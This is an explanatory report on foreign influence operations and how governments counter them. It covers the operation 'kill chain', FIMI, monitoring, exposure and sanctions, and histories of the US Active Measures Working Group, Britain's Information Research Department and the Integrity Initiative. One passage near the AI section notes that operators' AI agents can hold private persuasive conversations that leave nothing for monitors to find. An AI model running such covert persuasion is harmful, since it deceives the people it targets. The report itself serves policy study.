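# Can governments counter influence operations run with AI? The record of exposing foreign propaganda

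## What influence operations are and what governments do about them

An influence operation is an organized effort, usually hidden or disguised, to change what a foreign public believes or does. Soviet officials called such work "active measures" and used forged documents, front organizations and planted newspaper stories. Russia, China, Iran and many other states now rely largely on websites, social media accounts and hired intermediaries. Since the Cold War, democratic governments have responded mainly by trying to find these operations and expose them publicly. Some have set up offices to do this, some pay outside researchers, and several have recently added sanctions and criminal charges. Researchers disagree about how much this achieves and about whether governments should do it at all, because an official who calls a message foreign manipulation may be intervening in a debate among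 citizens.

### How an operation works

Analysts often describe an influence operation as a "kill chain", a term from military and computer security for the steps an attacker must complete. Blocking one step can slow or stop the rest. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) sets out a chain of ten links based on the abuses that investigators at Meta, the owner of Facebook, deal with, though not every operator goes through all ten. In essence, operators choose a grievance, make material, hide its origin, put it in front of people, and try to get real people or news media to repeat it.

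Influence operations usually exploit grievances that already exist. In *Influence Operations Kill Chain*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier lists finding a society's social, economic and ethnic divisions as the first step. *AI and the Future of Disinformation Campaigns*, from Georgetown University's CSET, compares these operations to digital marketing, in which the seller studies an audience before addressing it. Russia's Internet Research Agency, a company whose staff posed as Americans online, tracked the size of American social media groups, how often members posted and how many comments each post drew. Elections and sudden news give operators their best openings. The European External Action Service (EEAS, 2026), the European Union's diplomatic service, linked nearly half of the 540 incidents it recorded in 2025 to particular events. Before that year's elections, Russian operators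 exploited the issue of immigration in Germany and hostility to refugees in Poland.

Operators can produce material without much skill. They copy genuine articles, translate them, add a slant, or hire someone else to write. In 2020, people from the Internet Research Agency ran a website called PeaceData, recruited freelance writers through job boards and paid them through PayPal. The writers, who did not know whom they were working for, provided fluent articles and helped disguise who was behind the site.

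Hiding the source takes more work. Operators buy web domains, email addresses and phone numbers, then build personas, fake identities that post, write or converse as if they were real people. A persona is more convincing if the same name and face appear on several platforms with a job and a history. States also hire contractors, who provide labour and make it easier for the state to deny involvement. Of the roughly 3,000 channels that appeared most often in the 2025 incidents it examined, the EEAS classed only 9.5% as official or state-controlled and the rest as covert.

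Operators then need people to see the material. Many just post it and hope an audience finds it. Nimmo and Hutchins cite a Russian network that put a blog post about European politics on a forum for Pakistan's civil service. More careful operators buy advertisements, post links in sympathetic Facebook groups, email articles to editors or send stolen files to reporters.

All of this has little effect unless people outside the operation pass the story on. Once a real journalist or politician repeats it, the story has a respectable source and can survive the deletion of the original accounts. Schneier's earlier list, in Lawfare's *Toward an Information Operations Kill Chain*, includes the step of cultivating people who believe the story and encouraging them to take more extreme positions than they otherwise would. Most operators fail to get outsiders to spread their stories. Of the networks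 the EEAS followed in 2025, only a pro-Russian one that analysts call Storm-1516 drew real engagement and entered public debate.

Influence operations may continue after they fail or are discovered. When Twitter removed a persona belonging to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese network, the operators acquired existing accounts, gave them the same name and picture, and announced that this was the persona's new account.

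### Propaganda, disinformation and FIMI

Propaganda is the broadest of the three words. It covers any material meant to win people over to a cause or a state's position, whether true or false, signed or unsigned. In 2017 the Philippines' state news agency republished, word for word, an editorial from its Chinese counterpart, Xinhua, attacking the international ruling against China in the South China Sea. *Counter-FIMI* (Colley, 2026), a study for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, gives this as an example of how legal content-sharing agreements can lead a news outlet to spread propaganda unwittingly. An editorial is opinion, and it can be propaganda without containing a false statement.

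Disinformation is false or misleading material that someone spreads on purpose, often while hiding its source. In the campaign that researchers named Doppelgänger, Russian contractors copied the websites of *Der Spiegel*, *Le Point* and *Die Welt* at addresses similar to the real ones and filled the copies with their own articles. The copies falsely presented these articles as the outlets' work, whatever the articles argued.

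The EU uses the term foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI), which is defined by conduct, whether or not the content is true. The EEAS defines it as a "mostly non-illegal pattern of behaviour" that is manipulative, intentional and coordinated, and that threatens political values, procedures and processes. State or non-state actors, including their proxies, may be responsible. In 2024 American prosecutors alleged that RT, the Russian state broadcaster, had paid an American company called Tenet Media US$10 million through shell companies to make content for American audiences. Such a hidden payment is enough for an analyst to identify FIMI without checking every video for disinformation.

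The categories overlap (Doppelgänger is both FIMI and disinformation), but the choice of term has practical consequences. An official who works with FIMI does not have to rule on what is true. But most of the conduct is lawful, so police can act only where an operator has also committed an ordinary offence, such as fraud or money laundering. FIMI also applies only to foreigners, while operators imitate domestic partisans and depend on them to spread the message. Colley notes that researchers often acknowledge this link between foreign and domestic influence but rarely examine it.

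### The ladder of responses

Governments have five kinds of response, which run in rough order of force from monitoring through private warning, exposure and attribution to disruption.

Monitoring means watching for operations and recording them. Intelligence services follow foreign operators directly, specialized offices and government-funded researchers follow what appears in public, and platforms can see account and login data that outsiders cannot. Just over half of the 24 mostly wealthy countries in a 2023 survey reported having a body that coordinates this work across government, according to the OECD's *Facts not Fakes*. All of those bodies took their current form after 2015. Some, such as France's VIGINUM and Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, are allowed to look only at foreign operations. What monitors find also depends on where they can look. In 2025, 88% of the content that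 the EEAS recorded came from X, which the EEAS attributes partly to easier access to data there.

A government can privately warn someone who can act, without telling the public. A foreign ministry may protest to an embassy, or an intelligence service may brief a political party, an editor or a platform. Colley suggests private diplomacy when publicity would do more harm than good, chiefly because publicity can give a failing campaign an audience. According to Colley, Doppelgänger and Spamouflage arguably received far more press and political attention than their reach deserved. The drawback of private warnings is that outsiders cannot check whether they are sound.

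Exposure makes an operation public, with evidence, so that audiences, editors and platforms can discount it. Foreign ministries, specialized offices, platforms and funded researchers all publish such findings, sometimes without naming a culprit. The EEAS left 65% of its 2025 incidents unattributed, although it saw signs in them of coordination with Russian or Chinese networks. It concedes that exposure alone does not stop operations, and claims only that exposure damages the operator's reputation and raises costs.

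Attribution means naming who is behind an influence operation. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Pamment, Heap and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for this on real cases. According to a summary by the Ukrainian fact-checking outlet StopFake, an attribution needs evidence that the activity is an influence operation and that a particular state is behind it. Platforms hold much of the technical proof, and intelligence services hold much of the rest. The decision to publish is political because the accusation affects relations with the accused state, so a foreign ministry or head of government usually makes it. Colley thinks an accusation from many governments, such as the whole EU, looks more credible than one from a single government.

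Disruption is action against the operation or the people running it. Platforms remove accounts, demote posts and cut off advertising money. Police and prosecutors seize servers and domains and bring charges. Governments impose sanctions, which in the EU require every member state to agree, and military cyber units can take an operator offline temporarily. Sanctions need a named target, so attribution has to come first. Colley says account removals also require attribution, but the EEAS describes platforms removing networks for breaking their terms of service, which forbid fake accounts no matter who runs them. If so, a platform can disrupt an operation that no government has attributed.

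More forceful responses carry greater risks. After the United States and European countries restricted the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, Russia took measures against Western news organizations. At home, removing posts that look like ordinary partisan opinion can lead to accusations of censorship.

### State capacity and three questions

State capacity in this field is a government's ability to detect an operation, prove what it is, publish in time, be believed, and keep the work going through a change of government. A government can be strong in some of these and weak in others, and improving one may weaken another. Proof takes time, but most engagement with a post comes within a few hours. Some of the evidence comes from sources that intelligence services want to protect, and readers who cannot see it have only the government's word.

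The *DISRUPT White Paper* from PSSI, a Prague security institute, argues that EU member states can already detect operations and respond to them, but lose time passing cases from the people who detect operations to the people who disrupt them. That may be true of the better-equipped states, but speed does not help a government that its audience distrusts. Colley warns that accusations against Russia or China may carry little weight in countries on good terms with them. Political will also changes with administrations, and a ruling party that sympathizes with the content has little reason to investigate it. Legal rules can give an office some protection. Latvia, for instance, adopted binding by-laws for its coordination group in 2023. But a law does not oblige a new government to fund an office or listen to it.

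Three questions help in judging any attempt to counter an influence operation. The first is whether it changed the operator's behaviour or the audience's beliefs. Either would count as success, but operators leave traces when they stop, move or rebuild, while beliefs show up only in surveys and experiments. The second is how much credibility, meaning trust, the government or a body it funds lost through error, overreach, secrecy or apparent bias. The third is how domestic politics treated the attempt, and in particular whether the body behind it was politicized, meaning that people came to see it, rightly or wrongly, as serving one domestic side, which can happen even when its work is accurate.

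### Why effects are hard to measure

To measure how an operation changed people's beliefs, a researcher needs a control group of similar people who did not see the material. But operators target people who already lean their way, so even before the operation begins, those who will see the posts differ from those who will not. Platforms then delete the posts, which makes it hard to work out who saw them. Wanless (2020), in *On Disinformation*, observes that effects are hard to measure even when there is clear evidence of an operation.

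*Measuring the Effects of Influence Operations* (Bateman, Hickok and colleagues, 2021) reports on a review of 82 studies that compared exposed with unexposed people. Most concerned newspapers, radio and television, where years of exposure can shift votes. Ukrainians who repeatedly watched Russian-backed channels, for example, appeared more likely to vote for pro-Russian candidates. Twenty-one studies dealt with social media. Only one tested whether foreign governments can use social media to sway voters in a democracy, policymakers' main worry since 2016, and it found no effect on the beliefs of American Twitter users. One null result on one platform gives little support either to the view that such operations never work or to alarm about them. No study in the review measured effects over weeks or months, which is how long an election campaign lasts.

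Operators' own claims about their influence are unreliable because they have reasons to exaggerate. In 2018, shortly before the American midterm elections, the Internet Research Agency lost about a hundred Instagram accounts, then claimed it had already swung the vote. The claim met with ridicule. Nimmo and Hutchins call this tactic "perception hacking" because it aims to make people believe the operator has influence it lacks. Contractors also want to impress their clients, and the EEAS found that fake accounts had inflated the view counts on Doppelgänger's posts. Officials who repeat such figures to show how serious the threat is help the operator promote itself.

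The effects of influence operations are hard to measure mainly because the operations amplify existing quarrels. If Russian accounts post about immigration in a country already arguing about it, and a party hostile to immigrants then gains votes, no survey can show how many of those votes the accounts produced. Colley adds that any effect a foreign operation has will come through domestic politicians, influencers and media, who have their own reasons for saying what they say.

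Measuring the effect of a government's response is harder still. Changes in circulation are easy to count. When the EU banned RT in March 2022, visits to its site through social media fell by 70%, and its traffic worldwide by 18%, until RT set up mirror sites and other ways round the ban. The Breakout Scale also measures circulation, rating in six steps how far an operation has spread beyond its own accounts. Deterrence can't be counted in this way, because nobody can show why an operator did not act. Courchesne and colleagues (2021), in *Review of social science research on the impact of countermeasures*, found 223 studies of countermeasures, most of them about fact-checking and similar corrections, and none that measured effects on the operators. Bateman and Jackson (2024), in *Countering Disinformation Effectively*, expect the gaps in research to last for generations. Judgements about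 how well particular governments' responses worked therefore rest mostly on indirect evidence, such as what operators did next and who kept repeating the story.

AI may make influence operations more effective. At the start of 2024, Bateman and Jackson thought that AI-generated material might not be a "game changer", because making a falsehood more realistic or personal does not necessarily make people believe it. The EEAS counted 147 incidents involving AI in 2025, up from 41 the year before, though it judged much of the output poor and the real engagement low. These operators were using AI to produce and translate content, which is the easier part of the job. Winning over real people one at a time, as PeaceData's recruiters did by message and email, has taken much more work, and AI agents can now hold such conversations with little or no human direction. An operator who uses them does not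 need a journalist to repeat the story, and a private exchange leaves no public post for monitors to find. The evidence that most operations reach hardly anyone comes from operators who broadcast, and it may not apply to operators who use private conversations.

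## The Active Measures Working Group, 1981–1992

American officials exposed Soviet forgeries in the early Cold War, then largely stopped. In 1961 Richard Helms, who later ran the CIA, described to Congress 32 forgeries that the agency had found in four years. By 1975 the United States had no organized effort to expose such material. Schoen and Lamb (2012), in *Deception, Disinformation, and Strategic Communications*, a study for the US National Defense University, trace the decline to three changes. Presidents wanted arms treaties with Moscow and avoided quarrels over lesser matters. Revelations that the CIA and FBI had spied on American citizens made both agencies wary of anything close to domestic politics. And the CIA, under William Colby, cut its counterintelligence staff, leaving only a handful of people to follow Soviet deception. Meanwhile, the KGB, the Soviet security service, had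 enlarged its disinformation department in 1971, put a general in charge and renamed it Service A.

An incident in September 1980 showed how unprepared Washington had become. The KGB forged a White House paper describing a secret plan by President Carter to set Black Americans against Black Africans, and TASS, the Soviet news agency, spread the story abroad. The White House called the paper a forgery but refused to say who had made it. The *Washington Post*'s reporter had to guess, and the article said that Carter's opponents, including Ronald Reagan, might be responsible.

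Reagan took office in 1981 wanting to confront the Soviet Union. Two State Department officials, Mark Palmer and Robert Peck, persuaded the secretary of state that the department should lead a response, then took the idea to Dennis Kux, a career diplomat in its intelligence bureau. Some CIA officials also wanted the State Department in charge, because they expected the public to trust it more than the CIA. Kux formed the Active Measures Working Group with the CIA, the FBI, the Defense Department and the US Information Agency (USIA), which ran American information work abroad. A separate, classified group on the White House's national security staff handled covert replies.

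The group had no budget, and its chairman could not give orders to members from other agencies. It met once a week at most, and everyone on it had another job. Fewer than 20 people, all part-time, produced the group's public reports. Its first report, in October 1981, ran to four pages, and the State Department sent out 14,000 copies. When the group started a series of short papers called Foreign Affairs Notes, two officials stuffed the envelopes themselves. Printing and mailing 5,000 copies of its 1987 report cost $12,000.

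The CIA's best estimate in 1982 was that the Soviet Union spent $3–4 billion a year on active measures. Schoen and Lamb emphasize the contrast with the American figures, which is real, but the figures are not fully comparable. The Soviet figure is an outsider's estimate of a worldwide effort, while the American figures leave out the embassies, CIA stations and informants that supplied the group's evidence.

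### Report, analyze, publish

Kux's group worked in three steps, which its members called "report, analyze, publicize". First, it asked USIA posts around the world to send in every forgery and planted story they found. The CIA added its own finds and kept a computerized database of forgeries.

The analysts first judged the quality of the document. Soviet forgers were professionals, so crude work usually pointed to Libya or to a crank. The analysts then looked for small mistakes, such as an outdated cable-numbering system or a place name transliterated from Russian. In 1983, forged cables attributed to the US embassy in Rome blamed Washington for the shooting of Pope John Paul II. They were excellent forgeries, but the spelling of "Brasilia" suggested a Russian original. Finally, the analysts asked whom the document would help and whether it matched current Soviet propaganda. Defectors taught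 them what to look for, above all Stanislav Levchenko, who had run active measures for the KGB in Tokyo.

The group published its findings through press conferences, the Notes and, from 1986, long reports that Congress required. It also sent teams abroad to brief security services and journalists. The first team, in spring 1983, visited six countries in eight days. Kux thought the briefings worked because people dislike being duped, and the teams could show them how it had happened. There is some evidence that he was right. An Austrian publication that received a forged document checked with the US embassy before printing anything, and the Austrian press reported the forgery as Soviet disinformation.

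Kux limited the group to exposing falsehoods it could prove, after a well-informed TASS official picked its facts apart at an early press conference. He later called it his "bleakest day in the Foreign Service". From then on, the group published only when it thought it could convince an impartial panel of judges. Kathleen Bailey, who led it in 1986 and 1987, recalled that it frequently knew a story was Moscow's work but kept quiet because it could not prove it. *What's Old Is New Again* (Walton, 2022), a Harvard historian's study of the group's methods, reports her account.

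This caution saved the group from at least one serious mistake. In 1983 a tape surfaced of an apparent conversation between Reagan and Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, that made Thatcher look bad. The group announced that the tape was fake and nearly told CBS that the Soviets had made it, but held back because the target seemed wrong for a Soviet forgery. Six months later the British rock band Crass admitted making it.

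The group was also limited to evidence that the agencies would release. The CIA and FBI worried that publicity would betray their sources, and they decided in advance what their members could share. The Notes therefore relied on open material, often the Soviets' own publications. The published cases are the ones the group could prove in public, and they may not have been the most important operations. Besides exposing lies, the group published accurate information intended to embarrass Moscow, including yearly lists of expelled Soviet officials and a paper on Soviet trawlers depleting West African fish stocks.

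For political reasons, the group left some cases unpublished that it could have proved. In 1983 Israeli officials gave Ed Koch, the mayor of New York, a forged transcript of talks between the American defense secretary and the Saudi government. FBI agents visited Koch to ask where he had got it, and he complained that the government was trying to stop him commenting on national policy. When the group drafted a statement for the State Department's spokesman, it was told, as Kux remembered it, to "go away and shut up". The group also avoided the subjects of Soviet payments to American journalists and Soviet influence inside allied countries.

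The group came closest to a partisan fight in 1982, over the movement to freeze the building of nuclear weapons. Reagan said that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating the movement's honest supporters. Asked for evidence, the White House pointed to the group's papers. One of them correctly described the World Peace Council as a Soviet front, but that did not show that Moscow steered the American movement. Edward Boland, a Democratic congressman, released a House intelligence committee report on Soviet active measures and said that Soviet agents had had "no significant influence" on the freeze campaign.

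The group's most eager backers were conservatives. Newt Gingrich, then a Republican congressman, wrote the 1985 requirement for a public report. In 1986 the State Department added a small permanent office on active measures, partly under pressure from the political right, according to a 1987 press report, *K.G.B. Runs Commerce Unit, U.S. Says*. Some career diplomats saw the effort as a way to placate Reagan's appointees, but opposition in Congress remained mild. Lee Hamilton, a senior Democrat, asked about the cost and timing of a report, but neither party campaigned to abolish the group. Kux's insistence on a dry, factual style probably helped, as did the group's habit of accusing a foreign government and not American citizens.

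### The Olympics letters

In July 1984, weeks before the Los Angeles Olympics, KGB officers in Washington mailed letters to the Olympic committees of 20 African and Asian countries. The letters carried the name of the Ku Klux Klan and threatened to shoot or lynch athletes who came to the Games. The Soviet Union was boycotting the Games in retaliation for the American boycott of the 1980 Moscow Olympics, and it wanted other countries to stay away too.

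Walton describes a CIA analysis of letters sent in the Ku Klux Klan's name. The agency sent it to officials eleven days before the Olympics opened. The letters were postmarked within half an hour's drive of Washington. Their grammar suggested a writer whose first language was Slavic, and they put a hyphen between "Ku" and "Klux", which the Klan did not do. Soviet media picked up the story suspiciously fast and dropped the hyphen. The FBI, which watched the Klan closely, also knew the group had never shown interest in Asians or in which countries attended the Olympics.

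These clues pointed to Moscow without proving it. According to Schoen and Lamb, proof came from an FBI source inside the KGB who had helped to produce the letters. They identify the source as Sergei Motorin. Walton thinks it was more likely Valery Martynov, another KGB officer in Washington, and notes that no public document settles the matter. The group could not print what the source had said without putting his life at risk, so it worked out with the FBI which details were safe to release. (Moscow later executed both men, after Aldrich Ames, a Soviet agent inside the CIA, betrayed them.)

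No country that received the letters withdrew its athletes. Schoen and Lamb count this as a major victory, and it may have been one, but public exposure can't have contributed much to it. Attorney General William French Smith didn't denounce the letters as a Soviet operation until August, at the end of the Games by Walton's account. If exposure kept any country from withdrawing, it did so earlier, when American diplomats privately reassured the governments concerned. Some of those governments might have sent their teams anyway.

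### The AIDS story

In July 1983 the *Patriot*, a pro-Soviet newspaper in India, printed an anonymous letter, supposedly by a well-known American scientist. It claimed that the Pentagon had created AIDS as a weapon and planned to move its experiments to poorer countries. Service A had written the letter. For about two years the story stayed in minor publications, most of them friendly to Moscow or under KGB control. In 1985 *Literaturnaya Gazeta*, an official Soviet weekly, picked it up. The Soviet press then reported the claim as fact, without mentioning that it came from a letter to a friendly newspaper.

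Jacob Segal, a retired biophysicist in East Germany whom Walton describes as a Service A recruit, then wrote a 52-page booklet in support of the story. He argued that American military scientists had made HIV by joining two natural viruses in a laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, and that prisoners used in experiments had carried it to New York. The booklet circulated widely in Africa in 1986. That October the *Sunday Express*, a British tabloid with no sympathy for Moscow, made the story its main front-page item, and an international news agency passed it on. In 1987 alone the story appeared more than 40 times in the Soviet press and ran in over 80 countries and 30 languages.

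The story drew on real events. Fort Detrick had housed an American biological weapons programme until President Nixon shut it down. In 1972 Americans learned that their own Public Health Service had enrolled some 600 Black men in a study of untreated syphilis by promising them free medical care. Readers who knew this had some reason to believe the government was capable of what the story alleged.

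The CIA detected the AIDS campaign through its monitoring service, which read foreign newspapers and listened to foreign radio, rather than through a spy. The service had seen the *Patriot* article and then watched the Soviet press repeat it. Since this evidence was already in print, the group could publish it without endangering anyone. It put out a Note on the campaign in July 1987 and covered the campaign at length in its second annual report.

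The two main accounts disagree about when the US State Department's *Soviet Influence Activities* (1987) appeared. Walton says spring 1987, and Schoen and Lamb say August. The cover is dated August 1987, with "Released October 1987" printed beneath. The report can't have appeared in spring, because the State Department says it covers June 1986 to June 1987. So the group finished it in August, and the public got it in October.

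The report drew little notice until the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, complained about it. At a meeting in Moscow on 23 October, he held up an underlined copy in front of George Shultz, the American secretary of state, and said it was "nourishing hatred" of the Soviet Union. (Schoen and Lamb imply that the meeting was on 27 October, but their notes cite a TASS dispatch about it from the 23rd.) Shultz had not read the report. He refused to apologize, told Gorbachev that the AIDS story was "bum dope", and listed other hostile Soviet acts. The quarrel made the report famous in Washington.

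A week later, on 30 October, the Soviet Union promised to disavow the story. In early November the government newspaper *Izvestia* published an article by two Soviet scientists who rejected the story and claimed they had protested against it earlier. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Yevgeny Primakov, head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, admitted that Service A had invented the story.

### Why Moscow backed down

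Schoen and Lamb conclude that the group's work sped up Gorbachev's decision to restrain disinformation against the United States. The order of events supports them. Gorbachev had a marked copy of the report and cited details from it, and the promise came within days. The Soviet press stopped calling the report a pack of lies and began to complain more mildly about an "enemy image". In 1988 the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on disinformation and set up a fax line for complaints.

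Their account of Gorbachev's reasons is much weaker. They rely on memoirs and interviews with Americans, many of them members of the group, and cite no Soviet record of the decision. They suggest that Gorbachev may have looked into the report's claims after the meeting and found them true. Herbert Romerstein, the group's leading expert, said the AIDS stories stopped as if someone had turned off a tap, but he had spent years on the work and was not a neutral judge of it.

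Gorbachev also had a strong reason to remove irritants, because he was about to visit Washington, where in December he and Reagan signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles. Accounts differ by weeks on when he told Charles Wick, the head of USIA, that there would be no more disinformation. Schoen and Lamb place the remark days after the quarrel with Shultz. Walton places it at the December summit, which fits Gorbachev's travels better. If Walton is right, Gorbachev made the promise while he was trying to secure a treaty. Schoen and Lamb themselves accept that he might have reached the same decision without the group.

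The earlier record supports this explanation. The group had exposed Soviet operations for six years and saw no drop in their number. The forgeries it detected rose from four in 1980 to twelve in 1983, although some of the increase may reflect better detection. In January 1987 Moscow began spreading a new false story, that the CIA had killed the members of an American cult who died at Jonestown in Guyana. Earlier exposures had embarrassed Soviet leaders but had not stopped the operations. By late 1987 such embarrassment threatened a goal of the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

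Washington also told Moscow it would not cooperate on AIDS research while the Soviet press blamed the Pentagon for the disease. Soviet scientists needed that cooperation to deal with AIDS in their own country. In one respect, this threat is a better explanation than the treaty, because it concerned only AIDS and Moscow gave up the AIDS story but not disinformation altogether. Schoen and Lamb mention the threat only in passing. Walton gives it more weight but does not show when Moscow received it or how Moscow responded, so its effect can't be separated from the summit's.

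The group probably helped, since years of American protests had not moved Moscow, yet the Soviet leader felt he had to answer its well-documented report. But a threat and a treaty also played a part, and exposure alone never made Moscow drop a campaign during the group's history.

There is almost no evidence for Schoen and Lamb's larger claim, that the group drove up Soviet spending on disinformation and helped to bankrupt the country. Some insiders believed that this spending had grown three to five times over the 1980s. Nobody has shown that the figure is right, or that the group, which was a part-time committee, caused the increase.

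### What the public went on believing

The belief that AIDS was man-made persisted after the campaign stopped. Walton cites a 2005 poll, taken 18 years after the disavowal, in which half of African Americans held that belief. The poll is the best available evidence on later belief, but it has serious gaps. It measured belief that someone had made the virus, which is broader than the Soviet claim that the Pentagon had made it. It cannot separate the KGB's influence from that of the syphilis study, which gave Black Americans a separate reason for suspicion. Without a comparable poll from before 1983, nobody can say whether belief had risen or fallen.

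Walton also links the campaign to South Africa, where President Thabo Mbeki denied that HIV causes AIDS and almost 330,000 people died preventable deaths. This link looks doubtful, because the KGB claimed that the Pentagon had built a virus that caused AIDS, which contradicts Mbeki's view.

The group did no better at measuring opinion. Schoen and Lamb found no surveys of foreign opinion before and after its briefings. They rely instead on praise from embassies and on a few newspapers, such as the Swiss *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, which examined the AIDS report and judged the American accusation "more than justified". This shows that some editors became more careful, which matters because a story needs outlets, but it is little evidence of what readers thought.

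American intelligence officials considered the danger modest. Robert Gates, then a senior CIA official and later its director, testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1985 under questioning from Joe Biden. According to Walton's summary, Gates thought active measures were generally an annoyance that used up American resources and posed no strategic threat. But Gates added that they could make the difference in a close election or legislative vote. His examples were the Dutch decision on whether to accept American missiles and a Spanish referendum on NATO. Both were undecided when he spoke and later went NATO's way, so neither shows Moscow winning a close vote, though Gates may still have been right that active measures could decide one.

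### The end of the group

Bailey left at the end of 1987, just after the group's greatest success. Her successor, Donald Sheehan, was a more junior diplomat with less power. The last Foreign Affairs Note appeared in January 1988, and David Hertzberg, who had written nearly all of them, moved to another post. The group met less often, and the CIA and FBI sent younger people to its meetings. For a time the FBI's representative was Robert Hanssen, who was spying for Moscow. Many of the group's supporters on the White House staff had already left after the Iran-Contra scandal over secret arms sales to Iran and aid to rebels in Nicaragua.

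Shultz may have hastened the decline. A career intelligence officer told Schoen and Lamb that Shultz came back from Moscow annoyed and ordered his staff to stop producing such reports. The claim rests on this one anonymous source, though Shultz's memoirs do treat the report as an irritant. In spring 1988 a House committee assigned the next report to USIA, possibly because members of the group had lobbied for this. Any order from Shultz had lapsed by August 1989, seven months after he left office, when the State Department published another volume of *Soviet Influence Activities* (1989).

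USIA's office for this work consisted of two people, Romerstein and Todd Leventhal. They were among the government's best experts, but they had less and less to work on. Moscow preferred to settle complaints through private talks, and the Soviet bloc began to fall apart in 1989, the year Romerstein retired. One member described the group's remaining meetings as "an exercise in nostalgia". Leventhal wrote its last report, published in June 1992, six months after the Soviet Union dissolved. He warned that other states and groups were taking up the same techniques and that someone would need to keep watching them. USIA was already moving the money for the work elsewhere. Leventhal left the government in 1996 and later returned to run a one-man operation at the State Department against false stories. The department became home to the Global Engagement Center in 2016.

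## Covert replies to propaganda by Britain and the United States

The Active Measures Working Group published its findings under the American government's name. For the three decades before that, Britain had replied to Soviet propaganda covertly. The Foreign Office created the Information Research Department (IRD) for this purpose in early 1948, paid for it from secret funds and never admitted that it existed while it was running. Two later efforts also relied on disguise to some degree. They were the Integrity Initiative, a charity's project with Foreign Office funding, and a set of fake social media accounts run for the American military.

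### The Information Research Department

The department's staff studied Soviet tactics and conditions in the Soviet Union, then wrote briefings, often from intelligence reports with the identifying details removed. They passed these to embassies, politicians, trade-union leaders, journalists and the BBC, who could use the contents but not name the source. Readers saw an article or book by someone with no evident tie to the government. *The Observer* reported in January 1978 that within a year of its creation the department was secretly subsidizing *Freedom First*, an anti-communist magazine sent to trade unionists. The department also supplied material and money for books from respected publishers, and some of those books were still in school and university libraries.

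The department became the largest in the Foreign Office, and its work expanded to opposing Arab nationalism after the Suez crisis of 1956 and President Sukarno of Indonesia in the 1960s. Progressive International's *Black Propaganda* (2026), an article on declassified files, describes a unit in the department that worked with MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, to invent organizations, forge documents and run front news agencies. Progressive International is a left-wing campaign network and is not neutral on British policy, but the files come from Britain's National Archives. On this account, part of a department founded to answer Soviet propaganda used the same methods as the KGB's Service A.

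The subsidy to *Freedom First* shows that the department addressed British citizens almost from the start. By 1951 the Labour government was worried about communists in unions and schools. The department's work at home seems to have stayed modest, and its own officials thought it controversial. In the early 1970s it also worked in Northern Ireland, which was part of the United Kingdom, and this work was far from its original purpose. *The Information Research Department, Unattributable Propaganda, and Northern Ireland*, a historian's article, traces that decision to the highest level and describes problems that limited the campaign's effect.

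Cull, Gatov and colleagues (2017) take a kinder view in *Soviet Subversion, Disinformation and Propaganda*, a study from the London School of Economics. They credit the department with steadily supplying facts about Soviet life through the 1950s and 1960s, and they think today's newsrooms, which have less money for long research, need something similar. They have a point, since many journalists could not have gathered such material themselves. But newsrooms could have used it just as well with the Foreign Office's name on it, unless the name would have made editors or readers reject it. In that case, the department was relying on readers not knowing where the material came from, which they would have thought important.

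David Owen, the Labour foreign secretary, closed the department in May 1977, after his predecessor, Anthony Crosland, had cut it back. People at the time disagreed about why. According to *The demise of the information research department in 1977*, a thesis on its last years, left-wing journalists thought its anti-communism had become an embarrassment, while right-wing Cold Warriors thought Owen was appeasing his party's left. In his 1991 memoir, quoted in the *Dublin Review of Books*, Owen wrote that the department had fallen "out of step with our more open democracy" and sat in a grey area between diplomacy and spying. Publicity can't have made him close it, because the press revealed the department only in 1978, when *The Guardian* named four of its own journalists who had been on the department's approved list. The revelations embarrassed newspapers and publishers that were still in business.

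### The Integrity Initiative

The Institute for Statecraft, a charity registered in Fife, Scotland, ran the Integrity Initiative to counter Russian disinformation, mainly by bringing together groups of experts in different countries. The Foreign Office gave the project £296,500 in 2017–18 and £1,961,000 the following year, according to The Ferret, a Scottish investigative outlet. The Initiative was much less secret than the IRD, with a website and a public Twitter account. But outsiders learned the details of its funding bids, and the names of many people involved, only in 2018, when hackers who claimed to belong to Anonymous broke into the charity's computers and published documents, which Russian state media promoted.

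The most damaging material was already public. In December 2018 the *Sunday Mail*, a Scottish newspaper, reported that the Initiative's Twitter account had shared articles attacking Jeremy Corbyn, the leader of the opposition Labour Party. Civil Society's *Foreign Office probes charity it funds for 'anti-Corbyn' bias* (2018) quotes some of the language, including a description of Corbyn as a "useful idiot" who "helped the Kremlin cause". Sir Alan Duncan, the responsible minister, first reacted with alarm and demanded a report on his desk by ten o'clock that morning, according to PoliticsHome's *Minister launches probe after government-backed charity shared posts critical of Jeremy Corbyn*.

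Two days later, on 12 December, Duncan defended the project in the House of Commons. He said that the Foreign Office paid only for work abroad and that its contract barred the charity from trying to influence British politics, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Institute for Statecraft* (2018). He also said the Twitter account simply passed on stories that mentioned Russia, whichever party they criticized. Emily Thornberry, Labour's foreign affairs spokeswoman, objected to public money paying for party politics, though not to countering Russian disinformation. As evidence, she cited the charity's funding application, which listed its Twitter followers among the ways it would deliver results, and that year's budget, which included £275,000 for raising press coverage and extending the reach of the website and the Twitter account. Duncan repeated his denial without explaining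 these entries.

He also told the House that the affair was Russian disinformation and that some people had been "fooled" by it. This was a poor answer to Thornberry, because the posts were genuine and anyone could have read them without a hacker's help. Russia may well have been behind the hack, though Duncan said at one point that the government knew its origin and later that it could not be certain. By treating an opposition question about real posts as a product of a Russian campaign, he gave Labour a new reason to think the project was aimed at them. Ian Murray, a Labour MP who supported the spending, asked whether the domestic posts were undermining the work abroad. Duncan called it "a perfectly fair question" and promised a review to keep the two apart.

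The Scottish Charity Regulator, OSCR, opened an inquiry the day after the debate and published its findings in 2019. It concluded that the Institute did not meet the legal test for a charity. The Integrity Initiative, one of its main activities, had not served its charitable purposes, and the private benefit to trustees was more than incidental. The trustees had breached their duty of care, some of them seriously, and their failure to supervise the Twitter account had caused "severe reputational damage". OSCR took no formal action because the trustees had cooperated and made changes. Two of them agreed to resign, and the charity gave up the Initiative. The findings do not establish who paid for the posts.

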